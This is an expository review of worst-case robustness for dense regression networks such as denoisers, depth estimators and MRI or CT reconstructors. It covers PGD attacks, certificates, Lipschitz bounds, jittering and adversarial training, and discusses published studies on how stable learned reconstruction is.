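# Foolproof robustness in dense regression, and why robustness to tested noise falls short of it

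## What a worst-case guarantee for an image-valued output would have to say

Dense regression is the task of predicting a continuous number at every position of an output such as an image, a depth map or a motion field. A dense regression network returns hundreds of thousands of numbers, whereas ordinary regression returns one, such as the price of a house. A person looking at the result cares more about edges, surfaces or lesions than about any one pixel. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) call such problems pixel-wise regression in *BadPart*. They list autonomous driving, augmented reality and video composition among the uses, and say researchers have paid too little attention to how these models behave under deliberate interference.

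The simplest case is denoising, which takes a grainy photograph and returns it without the grain. Monocular depth estimation takes one colour photograph and estimates the distance from the camera to the scene at every pixel. Training typically minimises the average absolute or squared difference between predicted and measured depth, as Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*. A frame from NYU Depth v2, a widely used indoor dataset, has 640 × 480 pixels, so a network working at that size takes in 921,600 numbers (three colour values per pixel) and returns 307,200. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the scanner records spatial frequencies, and software computes the picture from them. A complete recording would take several hours, while patients usually spend a few minutes in the machine, according to Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) in *Triggering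 hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*. Scanners therefore skip many of the frequencies, and the reconstruction method has to compensate for the missing data.

In all these tasks the network is a function f from Rⁿ to Rᴺ. Robustness concerns how much its output can change when the input changes a little.

### Inverse problems

Denoising and MRI reconstruction are both inverse problems. Someone wants an image x but has only measurements

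y = Ax + noise,

where A, the measurement operator, is a known matrix that describes the physics of the device. In denoising A changes nothing. In MRI it is a Fourier transform with many of its rows missing, so y has fewer entries than x. (In this notation the network's input is y and its task is to make f(y) close to x. Outside inverse problems, x below stands for the input.)

The kernel of A is the set of image changes v for which Av = 0. Adding such a v to the image leaves the measurements unchanged, so we cannot tell from them whether the true image is x or x + v. Any reconstruction method therefore has to assume something about which images are plausible. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) use this fact as the basis for explaining why learned reconstruction becomes unstable.

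A classical assumption is that images have few jumps. Total variation (TV) minimisation picks the image with the smallest sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, among all images whose measurements would agree with y to within the noise level η. In symbols, it minimises ‖∇x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) uses TV minimisation as the benchmark for neural networks because a theorem guarantees that, for images with few jumps and a suitable A, its reconstruction error is at most a constant times η.

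### Noise, chosen perturbations and the search for bad ones

A perturbation is anything added to the input. Random noise is a perturbation drawn from a probability distribution that does not depend on the network, usually a Gaussian with the same spread at every pixel. An adversarial perturbation is chosen, based on the network, to do as much damage as possible.

The perturbation budget is the largest perturbation size allowed, and it depends on how one measures size. The ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number. The depth network's 640 × 480 colour frame has 921,600 values, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget, is barely visible and gives an ℓ2 norm of about 30, because the square root of 921,600 is 960. But an ℓ2 budget of 30 also permits turning 300 black pixels white,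 which is easy to see.

The standard way to look for a bad perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. For an ℓ∞ budget ε and a regression network it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random perturbation δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε.
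2. Run the network on x + δ and measure how far the output has moved from f(x), or from the correct answer.
3. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to δ, which shows for each input number whether raising or lowering it would make matters worse.
4. Move every entry of δ by a small step α in the worse direction.
5. Cut any entry that has left the interval from −ε to ε back to its edge. This is the projection.
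6. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then start again from other random points and keep the worst perturbation of all.

For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens δ to length ε whenever it exceeds ε. The random start matters when the error is measured as distance from f(x), because at δ = 0 the output has not moved and the gradient gives no useful direction. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the search increases the error, by descending on its negative. Buğday and colleagues ran 150 steps, while other work stops at ten.

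The procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the ball. The error as a function of δ has many peaks, and gradient steps lead to a nearby one. Mądry and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain an attack has found the most harmful input, and that their experiments do not rule out isolated peaks that are much higher.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose that t is the correct output for the input x, and that someone reports a network to be robust at x. The report could mean any of these:

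| Claim | In symbols | Perturbations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Small average error under random noise | E‖f(x + w) − t‖₂² ≤ τ, with w drawn from N(0, σ²I) | All draws together, on average |
| Small error on the perturbations an attack found | ‖f(x + δᵢ) − t‖₂ ≤ τ for i = 1, …, k | k particular points |
| A guarantee | for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε₁: d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε₂ | Every point within the budget |

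Robustness claims differ mainly in whether they hold on average, for k particular cases, or for all cases. The average error can be small even if some errors are large. If one noise draw in a million produced a squared error of 1,000 and the rest produced none, the average would be 0.001, and a tester who drew ten thousand samples would probably miss the error.

Testing against a list of attacks leaves out every attack not on it, and how good the result looks depends on who searched and how hard. In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023), attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 pushed an ordinary network's depth estimates off by more than 10 metres. A black-box attack, which could query the network but had no access to its gradients, produced a mean error of only 0.924 metres after 5,000 queries. Anyone who had tried only the query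 attack would have thought the network fairly robust. The paper's hardened networks kept the error under 1 metre against the ℓ∞ attacks as well, which is a real improvement, but only against the attacks tested. A more thorough search can also make the same attack more damaging. *RefSR-Adv* (2026), which attacks networks that sharpen an image using a reference picture, reports that ten attack steps reduced one network's image quality by 1.77 decibels, while a hundred steps reduced the same network's quality by 4.07 decibels with the budget fixed at 8/255.

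Noise tests and attack tests establish empirical robustness, which means small error on the samples people tried. The guarantee in the last row of the table covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) state it in almost exactly this form for images and other structured outputs, though their method provides it with high probability rather than certainty.

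One can also put the guarantee as a maximum. The worst-case error is the largest output error that any perturbation within the budget can cause, and the guarantee holds exactly when this maximum, measured from f(x), is at most ε₂. A certificate is a proved upper bound on the output change for every perturbation within the budget. An attack gives a number on the other side, since whatever damage it found is damage that can happen:

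damage found by an attack ≤ true worst case ≤ certificate.

The exact worst-case value lies between the attack's result and the certified bound, and it can rarely be computed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the exact worst-case training objective intractable for modern networks, partly because the maximum ranges over a continuous set in a very high dimension. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*, a review by Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), notes that in image reconstruction people seldom solve the maximisation exactly and settle for a few gradient steps. A small gap between the attack's result and the certified bound leaves a narrow range for the true value, but when the gap is large, one cannot tell from the two numbers whether the attack was weak or the proof was loose.

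The Lipschitz constant of f expresses the same idea as one number. It is the smallest L for which ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ holds for every pair of inputs, or the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance. If L is at most 2, for example, a perturbation of size 0.5 moves the output by at most 1, whatever the input. A local Lipschitz constant restricts the comparison to inputs close to a given point or set. Here too, attacks give only a lower bound. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) measures robustness by attacking its networks and describes the result as effectively a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

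Averages can also creep back in through the choice of images. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, write the quantity they want to keep small as

E [ max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ ε of ‖f(y + e) − x‖₂² ].

The maximum inside the bracket covers every perturbation e, but the expectation outside it averages over images and their measurements. A network could therefore score well and still fail badly on a rare kind of image, such as a scan with an unusual tumour.

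### What the claim has to fix

The formula "for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε₁, d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε₂" leaves some terms unspecified, and a foolproof claim must define all of them.

A worst-case guarantee for an image-valued output first needs a threat model that specifies which perturbations are allowed and what the attacker knows. If a proof covers every perturbation in a ball, the attacker's knowledge no longer matters, but the guarantee must still state the ball's norm and radius and where the perturbation is applied. In MRI, where it is applied makes a difference. Genzel and colleagues perturb the measurements y directly. Gottschling and colleagues show some experiments that perturb the image before measurement, so only Ar, the part of the change r that the scanner registers, reaches the network. A bound for one kind of perturbation may not hold at the same radius for the other.

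The output distance d is hard to choose because a common distance can give the same value to a change that matters and one that doesn't. If a perturbation draws a white line 20 pixels long across a dark area of a 320 × 320 reconstruction, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √20, about 4.5. Brightening the whole picture by 1.4 per cent of the full range has the same ℓ2 norm, and no radiologist would mind it. Buğday and colleagues searched for tiny changes to the scanner data that would make two reconstruction networks add a short white line to the picture and leave the rest unchanged. For one of the networks, on brain scans, the structural similarity between the clean and the attacked reconstruction was 0.98 on average, where 1 means identical. If a certificate had allowed structural similarity to fall by up to 0.05, a typical result would have been within the tolerance. Kumar and Goldstein leave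 d open, since different outputs call for different measures, and mention perceptual distances, the overlap between regions and total variation as candidates. Total variation is the quantity that TV minimisation keeps small. Here it is applied to the difference between two images, so it is zero when one is a uniformly brightened copy of the other.

The guarantee must also specify the output tolerance ε₂, the largest acceptable change in the output. This tolerance has to suit the application. A depth error of ten centimetres is negligible for a car measuring depth fifty metres ahead, but far too large for a robot hand about to grasp a cup.

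A certificate may hold at one input or at all of them. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, fix an input z and a tolerance and look for the largest R such that no perturbation with ℓ2 norm up to R moves the output further than the tolerance. This R is the certified radius at z. Every other input has its own radius, which may be much smaller and has to be computed separately. A bound on the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space avoids these separate computations, but it treats every input as if it were the most sensitive one.

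Last, the proof has to concern the model that people run. Zhang and Frank point to a mismatch in two earlier regression methods that use randomized smoothing, which replaces a network with a summary of its outputs on many noisy copies of the input. The proofs for these methods show that the smoothed output at a perturbed input stays near the original, unsmoothed network's output at the clean input, but the user sees only smoothed outputs. Centring the guarantee on the smoothed prediction instead is easy to do in code, but according to Zhang and Frank it voids the proof. Their own certificate compares the smoothed model's outputs at the clean and perturbed inputs, though so far only for networks that return a single number.

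### Why the goal for classifiers does not carry over

Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns classifiers, for which many of these blanks have obvious answers. The claim to prove is that the label does not change, so the natural tolerance is zero and no one has to choose an output distance. A slightly perturbed picture of a cat should still show a cat, so the correct label stays the same. The inputs that receive one label form a region, and the distance from an input to the region's boundary is its margin. The size of the margin fully describes how robust the classifier's label is at that input.

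Auras and colleagues and Krainovic and colleagues both stress that a reconstruction or a depth map has no decision boundary. The output changes gradually and never flips from right to wrong, so any threshold between the two is one that people have set. Krainovic and colleagues also conclude that classification results based on the geometry of distances to a surface do not apply to inverse problems.

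Moreover, a correct output often has to change. If a chair in the photograph moves a little nearer to the camera, the correct depth map changes too, and a network whose output stayed the same would be wrong. Nguyen and Raff (2018) started from this problem in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*. The provable defences of the time relied on a classifier's prediction not changing at all under small perturbations, and Nguyen and Raff did not see how to adapt such defences to regression. Ideally, they wanted to penalise a network only where its output changes more between two inputs than the true function f* does. Since f* is unknown, they estimated the permissible change for each training example as the difference between its correct value and that of its nearest neighbour. During training, they sampled random points around each example and penalised the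 network whenever its output changed by more than this amount.

They tested the method on six regression targets, including house prices in Boston, murders per community and the position of a CT slice in the body, using small networks that return one number. The attack was PGD with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on normalised inputs. On five of the six targets, their penalty gave lower error under attack than two other defences and no defence. On the Boston data, the undefended network's mean squared error rose from 14.7 to 48.9 under attack. With the penalty it rose from 14.8 to 25.0, so the network became steadier while its error without attack barely changed. On the murder data, the penalty reduced error under attack from 2,010 to 287, but it also reduced error without attack from 1,840 to 252, in both cases by a factor of about seven. Most of that gain is therefore better prediction,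 which a table of errors under attack does not separate from greater steadiness. These results do not certify robustness, because the penalty is an average over random points and the test uses only one attack.

### Stability and correctness

The murder data mix two effects, stability and correctness. An output is stable if it moves little when the input moves little, and correct if it lies near the truth, t. The guarantee in the table covers only stability, because it compares f(x′) with f(x) and does not involve t.

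Stability alone does not make a network useful. A network that returns the same grey picture for every input satisfies the guarantee with ε₂ = 0 for every budget, and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Nguyen and Raff make this point in passing about constant functions. *To be or not to be stable, that is the question* (Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, 2022) gives an imaging example, a reconstruction method that ignores the measurements and always returns the average of all possible images. By the paper's definition, this method is stable against noise of any size, but its error can be as large as the distance from the average to the most unusual image. The paper's example of the other extreme is the pseudo-inverse, which undoes A algebraically. When A has no kernel, the pseudo-inverse is exact on noise-free data. But if A nearly erases some pattern, the pseudo-inverse has to magnify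 that pattern to recover it, and it also magnifies any noise in that direction.

A stability certificate does help with correctness once somebody knows the error on the unperturbed input. If d satisfies the triangle inequality, then

d(f(x′), t) ≤ ε₂ + d(f(x), t)

for every x′ within the budget. The last term requires the truth, which exists for test images and does not exist for the patient in the scanner.

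In an inverse problem with a kernel, analysing the network alone cannot supply that term. Let v lie in the kernel of A. The images x and x + v produce the same measurements, so f gives the same reconstruction for both. Since the images are ‖v‖₂ apart, the reconstruction must be wrong by at least ‖v‖₂/2 for one of them. A proof of correctness therefore needs an assumption about which images can occur. The theorem behind TV minimisation, for example, assumes that the image has few jumps. Depth estimation also needs such an assumption, because scenes of different sizes can produce identical photographs, as Liu and colleagues note. A picture of a doll's house and a picture of a real one may agree in every pixel. A depth network would then give the same depths for both and be metres out on at least one, even if no perturbation could change its output.

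## The view that ordinary training with noise is robust enough

TV minimisation has a supporting theorem because it explicitly assumes that images have few jumps. A neural network learns its assumptions from training images and has no comparable theorem. Genzel and colleagues argue that networks can still be as robust in practice as TV minimisation, and that adding random noise to the training measurements is enough, without any special defence. Their study, a 2020 preprint that a journal published in 2022, is the main evidence for this view.

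The view also has practical appeal because an MRI scanner normally has no attacker. Genzel and colleagues therefore regard random noise as the more realistic threat and the worst case as a check on what could go wrong in principle. But scanners also face disturbances other than random noise. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, mention failing coils, a drifting magnet and patients who move, and take these as a reason to study worst cases even without an attacker.

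### The same attack on networks and on TV minimisation

Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks on problems with fewer measurements than unknowns. In the easiest, the network had to recover a signal of 256 numbers from 100 random linear measurements. In others, networks had to recover handwritten digits, pictures of random ellipses from MRI-like or CT-like measurements, and real knee scans from the public fastMRI dataset. In the knee task, the network received 17,178 frequency values and returned 102,400 pixels.

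The simplest networks started from a crude inversion of the measurements and cleaned it up with a U-Net, a common image-to-image network that shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it again. The most elaborate, ItNet, alternated between a U-Net and a correction step that adjusts the picture to fit the measurements better.

For each noise level η, Genzel and colleagues searched for the perturbation e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ η that maximises ‖f(Ax + e) − x‖₂. They ran projected gradient descent from several random starting points, as many as 200 for the easiest task, and kept the perturbation that caused the largest error. In an earlier study that found networks unstable, Antun and colleagues had searched for bad perturbations only for the networks. Genzel and colleagues also attacked TV minimisation, which is harder because its output is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no formula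 to differentiate. They therefore wrote out the steps of an iterative solver as one chain of operations and computed gradients through it.

The table gives the average reconstruction error as a percentage of the size of the true image, at the highest noise level for each task. The noise level is the size of the perturbation as a percentage of the size of the measurements.

| Task and noise level | Method | No noise | Gaussian noise | Attack |
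|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant signals, 6% | TV minimisation | 0.00 | 9.74 | 17.21 |
| | ItNet | 0.45 | 5.33 | 16.42 |
| Handwritten digits, 10% | TV minimisation | 15.32 | 34.20 | 50.85 |
| | ItNet | 2.47 | 7.32 | 18.06 |
| Ellipses, MRI-like, 8% | TV minimisation | 0.44 | 5.52 | 20.72 |
| | ItNet | 1.45 | 2.50 | 18.98 |
| Knee MRI, 2.5% | TV minimisation | 8.39 | 8.65 | 12.96 |
| | ItNet | 7.08 | 7.22 | 9.20 |

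ItNet has a lower error under attack than TV minimisation in all four tasks, even though Genzel and colleagues tuned TV minimisation to the noise level. The margin is wide for digits, which have few exact jumps, and narrow for the signals and ellipses, which suit TV minimisation well. TV minimisation can have the lower error when the perturbation is very small. With an attack of 0.5 per cent on the ellipses, its error was 2.51 per cent and ItNet's was 2.81. Under the strongest attack on the piecewise constant signals, the plain U-Net did slightly worse than TV minimisation, with an error of 18.27 per cent. For the CT-like task, the study shows individual pictures but no averages.

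Every method did worse under attack than under Gaussian noise of the same size. On the knee scans, Gaussian noise raised the error of TV minimisation by 0.26 percentage points and the attack raised it by 4.57, about 18 times as much. For ItNet the increases were 0.14 and 2.12 points, a factor of about 15, so the gap is not specific to neural networks. Genzel and colleagues call the gap comparable for all methods, but on the ellipses that depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. The error under attack exceeded the error under Gaussian noise by similar amounts, 16.5 points for ItNet and 15.2 for TV minimisation. As a ratio, it was 7.6 times the error under Gaussian noise for ItNet and only 3.8 times for TV minimisation, mainly because ItNet removes random noise so well. A worst-case estimate based on a noise test would be further off for ItNet.

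At the highest noise level, the attack on the ellipses made ItNet produce ellipses that did not exist. When Genzel and colleagues applied TV minimisation to the same perturbed measurements, it produced them too. They concluded that the network was not at fault, because the perturbation had put a real ellipse-like feature into the measurements. The perturbations they found for TV minimisation did not transfer to the networks.

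Darestani and colleagues made a similar comparison with ℓ1-minimisation, a classical method in clinical use that favours images with few large wavelet coefficients. Using ten knee images, they designed perturbations against this method, two trained networks and an untrained network that is fitted afresh to each scan, then tested every perturbation on all four methods. The perturbations designed for a U-Net had little effect on ℓ1-minimisation, as Antun and colleagues had seen. But those designed for ℓ1-minimisation harmed it considerably and had little effect on the U-Net. A method can therefore look stable simply because nobody has attacked it directly.

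This does not conflict with the theorem for TV minimisation, or with similar theorems for ℓ1-minimisation. These theorems bound the error by a constant times the noise, and the constant need not be small. In the ellipse task, an 8 per cent attack produced an error of 20.72 per cent, about 2.6 times as large.

Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the four methods by robustness, because the search may have found the worst perturbation for one method and missed it for another. The narrow margins in the table call for the same caution. They do rank the methods by how well each recovers small details. On 22 knee scans with annotated pathologies, the most accurate network also recovered the pathologies best, and ℓ1-minimisation did worst. All four methods lost similar amounts of quality when moved to knee scans from another source. In these tests, the networks were more accurate without being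 visibly less reliable.

### No decision boundary to cross

Genzel and colleagues also give two reasons to expect such results. An attack on a classifier pushes the input across a decision boundary, which a reconstruction network doesn't have. Accurate and stable algorithms also exist for many inverse problems, and network designs often imitate them. ItNet, for example, is a classical iterative algorithm with a U-Net in place of one of its steps. They argue that it would be odd if such networks were badly unstable.

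They tested the argument by combining the two kinds of task. A reconstruction method recovered a digit from its measurements, a second network classified the picture, and the attack was designed to change the final label. Beyond a certain noise level, the classifier's accuracy dropped to zero, but in the examples shown, a person could still read the reconstructed digit, a 9. The same happened with TV minimisation as the reconstruction method, so the weak point was the classifier.

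The argument rules out fragility caused by jumps, but a function without jumps can still be steep. Multiplying every measurement by 1,000 is continuous, yet it enlarges every perturbation a thousandfold. Only measurement or proof can establish whether a trained network is steep. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022), a theoretical paper, supports the optimistic view for high noise, where networks can be very robust relative to the noise level. It also notes that networks often fail to reach high accuracy with even very little noise.

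### Why the training data must contain noise

Genzel and colleagues also found unstable networks when they trained without noise. They trained two versions of ItNet on the digits, one on exact measurements and one with jittering, which adds fresh random noise to the measurements each time the network trains on them. At an adversarial noise level of about 15 per cent, the error rose sharply in the version trained without jittering. In the CT-like task, under an attack of only 1 per cent, a U-Net trained without noise magnified distortions that were almost invisible in its input.

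Specialists in inverse problems call it an inverse crime to develop a method on simulated data that fit the assumed model exactly, because this favors reconstruction rules that are accurate but highly unstable. Using real scans does not automatically avoid the problem. Researchers usually record a complete scan, compute the reference image from it and then delete part of the recording to imitate a fast scan. The remaining measurements are noisy, but the reference image contains the same noise, so the two agree perfectly and the training data never include a mismatch between them. Genzel and colleagues recommend adding noise even to real measurements, and they varied its strength during training to include both clean and noisy examples.

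Jittering cannot make up for poor measurements. When the knee-scan experiments switched to the original fastMRI sampling pattern, which omits whole lines of frequencies, attacks produced line-shaped artefacts in reconstructions from both a network and TV minimisation.

### The best linear denoiser under attack

How much noise should one add, and can random noise really prepare a network for a perturbation chosen to do harm? Krainovic and colleagues answer both questions exactly for a simple case. Their robust risk R(f) is the worst-case squared error for perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to ε, averaged over images and their measurements. They compare it with the average error under random noise:

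jittering risk: J(f) = E ‖f(y + w) − x‖₂², with w drawn from N(0, σ_w²I).

Adversarial training tries to minimise the robust risk. At every training step, it searches for a harmful perturbation of each example and then adjusts the network to do better on the perturbed example. Jittering minimises the jittering risk instead, and only has to draw random numbers rather than search for perturbations.

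In the simple case, every image lies in a d-dimensional subspace of Rⁿ and has the form x = Uc, where the columns of U are orthonormal and c is a Gaussian vector. The average squared length of an image is σ_c². The measurement is y = x + z, where z is Gaussian noise with average squared length σ_z². This noise spreads evenly over all n dimensions, so the part inside the subspace has average squared length s² = σ_z²d/n.

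Among all linear estimators f(y) = Hy, the one with the smallest robust risk for large d is H = αUUᵀ. It projects the measurement onto the subspace, which removes all noise outside it, and then multiplies the result by

α = [σ_c² − εσ_c s / √(σ_c² + s² − ε²)] / (σ_c² + s²) if ε < σ_c, and α = 0 otherwise.

The formula follows from a short calculation once we know that H has this form. Before any attack, the denoiser makes two errors. It shrinks the image too much, by (1 − α)c, and it lets through some noise, αUᵀz. Together they have a typical length of √((1 − α)²σ_c² + α²s²). The most harmful perturbation points in the direction of this existing error, and the denoiser multiplies its length ε by α. The lengths therefore add up:

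R = (αε + √((1 − α)²σ_c² + α²s²))².

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the formula. The hard part of the proof is showing that no other linear estimator does better.

Suppose that σ_c² = 1, s² = 0.1 and ε² = 0.1. With no attack to prepare for, the best α is 1/1.1 = 0.909. The robust choice is 0.9/1.1 = 0.818. Moving from the first to the second has these effects:

| | Ordinary denoiser, α = 0.909 | Robust denoiser, α = 0.818 |
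|---|---|---|
| Squared error without attack | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| Squared error under the worst attack | 0.347 | 0.331 |

The robust denoiser is 10 per cent worse than the ordinary one on clean data and less than 5 per cent better under attack. In this example, the ordinary denoiser is already close to the best any linear method can do, which favours the view that no special defence is necessary. But even the best linear method has more than three times as much squared error under attack as without it.

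If ε is at least σ_c, the attacker can cancel the whole image, and the best estimator returns zero for every input. Krainovic and colleagues trained U-Nets adversarially for denoising and found the same behaviour at about the predicted attack strength.

Jittering gives an estimator of the same form, with α = σ_c²/(σ_c² + s² + dσ_w²). More noise means more shrinkage, so for any ε below σ_c there is a noise level at which jittering gives exactly the robust α. In the example, the noise inside the subspace must have squared length dσ_w² = 0.122, slightly more than the attacker's 0.1. But jittering also adds noise in all the other dimensions. If the subspace has a tenth of all dimensions, the total squared length is 1.22, which is about twelve times the attacker's 0.1 and more than the squared length of the image itself.

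This equivalence does not hold for most other inverse problems. A blurring camera, for instance, weakens some patterns more than others, and the estimator must magnify the weakened ones to recover them. An attacker can concentrate a perturbation in the directions that the estimator magnifies most, whereas jittering spreads noise evenly across all directions, with a single setting, σ_w. The two optimal estimators always coincide only when A preserves all patterns in the subspace equally well. For the general case, Krainovic and colleagues conjecture a formula for the robust optimum, which agrees with their simulations. In those simulations, jittering falls short of the optimum, usually by a small amount.

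### Jittering and adversarial training in U-Nets

Krainovic and colleagues then trained U-Nets on three tasks: denoising photographs, deblurring photographs (deconvolution) and reconstructing knee MRI scans from about a quarter of the measurements. For each task they compared standard training, jittering and adversarial training, and attacked the trained networks with projected gradient descent. They chose the jittering level by trying many values on validation data.

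For denoising, the standard network was already fairly robust. Jittering made it as robust as adversarial training did, with a lower error on clean data. The best jittering levels matched the theoretical prediction well, although a U-Net is not linear and photographs do not lie in a subspace. For deconvolution and MRI, the standard network was much more sensitive. Jittering helped considerably, but adversarial training gave a lower error under attack. Adversarial training also took more computation, by a factor equal to the number of search steps per example, which was three in the measurements. To avoid this search, Raj and colleagues proposed in 2020 training a second network to generate the perturbations.

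Jittering tends to produce smoother images than adversarial training, most noticeably in deconvolution. In a medical image, this smoothing can remove the detail that matters.

The MRI network with standard training was visibly sensitive to perturbations with 0.3 per cent of the energy (squared length) of the measurements, or a noise level of about 5.5 per cent in the earlier table. Genzel and colleagues tested only up to 2.5 per cent on their knee scans and used jittering throughout, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that ordinary training is adequate for denoising, but that problems with missing or weakened data need at least jittering. Krainovic and colleagues describe the literature on jittering as split, because another study found that a deblurring network trained with jittering remained sensitive to attacks.

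They also observe that in most published experiments, the squared error an attack causes grows roughly in proportion to the perturbation's energy. Imaging networks thus seem to behave as if they had a finite Lipschitz constant of moderate or large size, with no sudden collapse. This pattern appears in the attacks people have tried, but nobody has derived it from the networks themselves.

### Training against the worst distribution

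*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent form of robust training. The imagined adversary changes the distribution of the measurements instead of perturbing each one within a fixed ball. It leaves the true images unchanged, because the uncertainty is in the scanner and its noise. The adversary may move any measurement any distance, provided the squared distance averages at most ρ over the data. With ρ = 0.01, it could leave 99 per cent of the measurements alone and move the rest by a distance of 1.

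If the reconstruction method has Lipschitz constant L and average squared error R₀ on the original data, then

worst-case average squared error ≤ (√R₀ + L√ρ)².

The bound holds because moving the measurements by a distance t adds at most Lt to the reconstruction error, and the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares. For the denoiser αUUᵀ, whose Lipschitz constant is α, the bound with ρ = ε² equals the robust risk that Krainovic and colleagues minimise. A small L makes a method safe against large changes but may increase R₀.

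In a linear test, van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues trained a matrix to differentiate signals made of five or ten sine waves. The trained matrix responded strongly to five or ten patterns and hardly at all to others. It no longer amplified directions in which real signals never vary, since these could only contribute noise.

For deep networks, the training procedure replaces the exact worst case with an approximation that is easier to compute. It draws a few Gaussian perturbations of each clean measurement and gives more weight to those that cause larger errors. In practice, this is close to jittering with an emphasis on the worst draws.

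They tested the method on CT scans at radiation doses from 1,000 photons per measurement down to 30. At the highest dose it did about as well as a U-Net trained on noisy scans in the ordinary way, and at low doses its error was clearly lower. The ordinary U-Net had seen only the highest dose in training, so the result shows better tolerance of unfamiliar noise. They also measured how much each network's output changes per unit of input change in random directions. The ordinary U-Net's output changed less, which they suggest is probably because it returned much the same blurred picture for every input. They did not run gradient attacks on either network.

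### Averages over images and unfinished searches

The robust risk and the distributional bound are both averages over images. If a network's robust risk were exactly 0.01, at most 1 per cent of images could have a worst-case squared error above 1, because otherwise the average would be larger. But a radiologist could not tell from the robust risk whether a particular scan was among that 1 per cent.

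Krainovic and colleagues can calculate the robust risk for the linear denoiser. For a U-Net, they can only search for the worst perturbation of each image and average the resulting errors. If the search misses a worst perturbation, it underestimates the risk, and even the statement about 1 per cent of images would be unsupported.

Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their attacks optimal, but offer indirect evidence that the attacks were good enough. The gap between adversarial and random noise was consistent across tasks, and the same attack exposed the ItNet trained without noise. That makes a gross failure of the search less likely, but a gradient-based search could still have missed a harmful perturbation. Instead of a search, the distributional bound requires a proved upper limit on L for the trained network, and van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues do not compute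 one for their U-Nets.

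## The view that accuracy on incomplete data brings instability

A lower limit on a network's Lipschitz constant is easier to prove than an upper one, needing only a few lines of algebra, and it supports a more pessimistic view. When measurements are incomplete, two very different images can produce almost the same data. A method that recovers both accurately must turn a tiny difference in its input into a large difference in its output. Anders Hansen, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, and several co-authors have developed this view since 2019, first through experiments on published networks and then through a theory that covers every reconstruction method, learned or not.

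### Six networks and three tests

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019, published in *PNAS* in 2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks that performed well and differed in design, training images and amount of missing data. AUTOMAP reconstructs MRI scans from 60 per cent of the full recording, Deep MRI from 33 per cent, DAGAN from 20 per cent and MRI-VN from 15 per cent. Ell 50 and Med 50 share a design and reconstruct CT scans from 50 lines of X-ray data, but Ell 50 was trained on images of ellipses and Med 50 on medical images.

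To test for sensitivity to tiny perturbations, they looked for a small change r to the image x that moves the reconstruction as far as possible. Their search climbed the gradient of

½‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖₂² − (λ/2)‖r‖₂²,

where the term with λ keeps r small in place of a fixed perturbation budget. In some runs they measured the distance from the true image x instead of from f(Ax), and AUTOMAP's output then showed quite different artefacts. Stopping the search early gave them weaker perturbations, so they could watch a reconstruction decay in stages.

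To see whether the networks kept small details, they drew playing-card suits and the words "CAN U SEE IT" on the images. These marks were plainly visible, so a network that lost them might also lose a small tumour. Finally, they changed the number of measurements, because conventional methods improve with more data and some MRI scanners let the user change the amount for every scan.

Dashes in the table mark tests that the main article does not describe.

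| Network | Tiny perturbations | Added symbols and letters | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Severe distortion | Preserved | Quality improves |
| AUTOMAP | Severe distortion | Preserved | Design does not allow it |
| MRI-VN | Misleading artefacts | Partly lost | Quality stagnates |
| Med 50 | Moderately unstable, with clear artefacts | – | Quality falls |
| DAGAN | – | Badly blurred | Quality falls |
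| Ell 50 | – | None visible | Quality falls most steeply |

The weakest perturbation of Deep MRI is the most worrying because it was invisible in the image and still produced a false reconstruction that looked plausible. Any clinician would reject the picture produced by the strongest one. AUTOMAP's failures looked like ordinary scanner noise, so a radiologist would have had little reason to distrust the picture even as a heart that Antun and colleagues had drawn on the brain gradually vanished. AUTOMAP had been trained on measurements with added white noise, so training with some noise does not always prevent such failures.

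The last column matters in practice because if a network gets worse or doesn't improve when it receives more data, each sampling pattern needs its own network. Antun and colleagues estimate that a clinic might need hundreds of networks.

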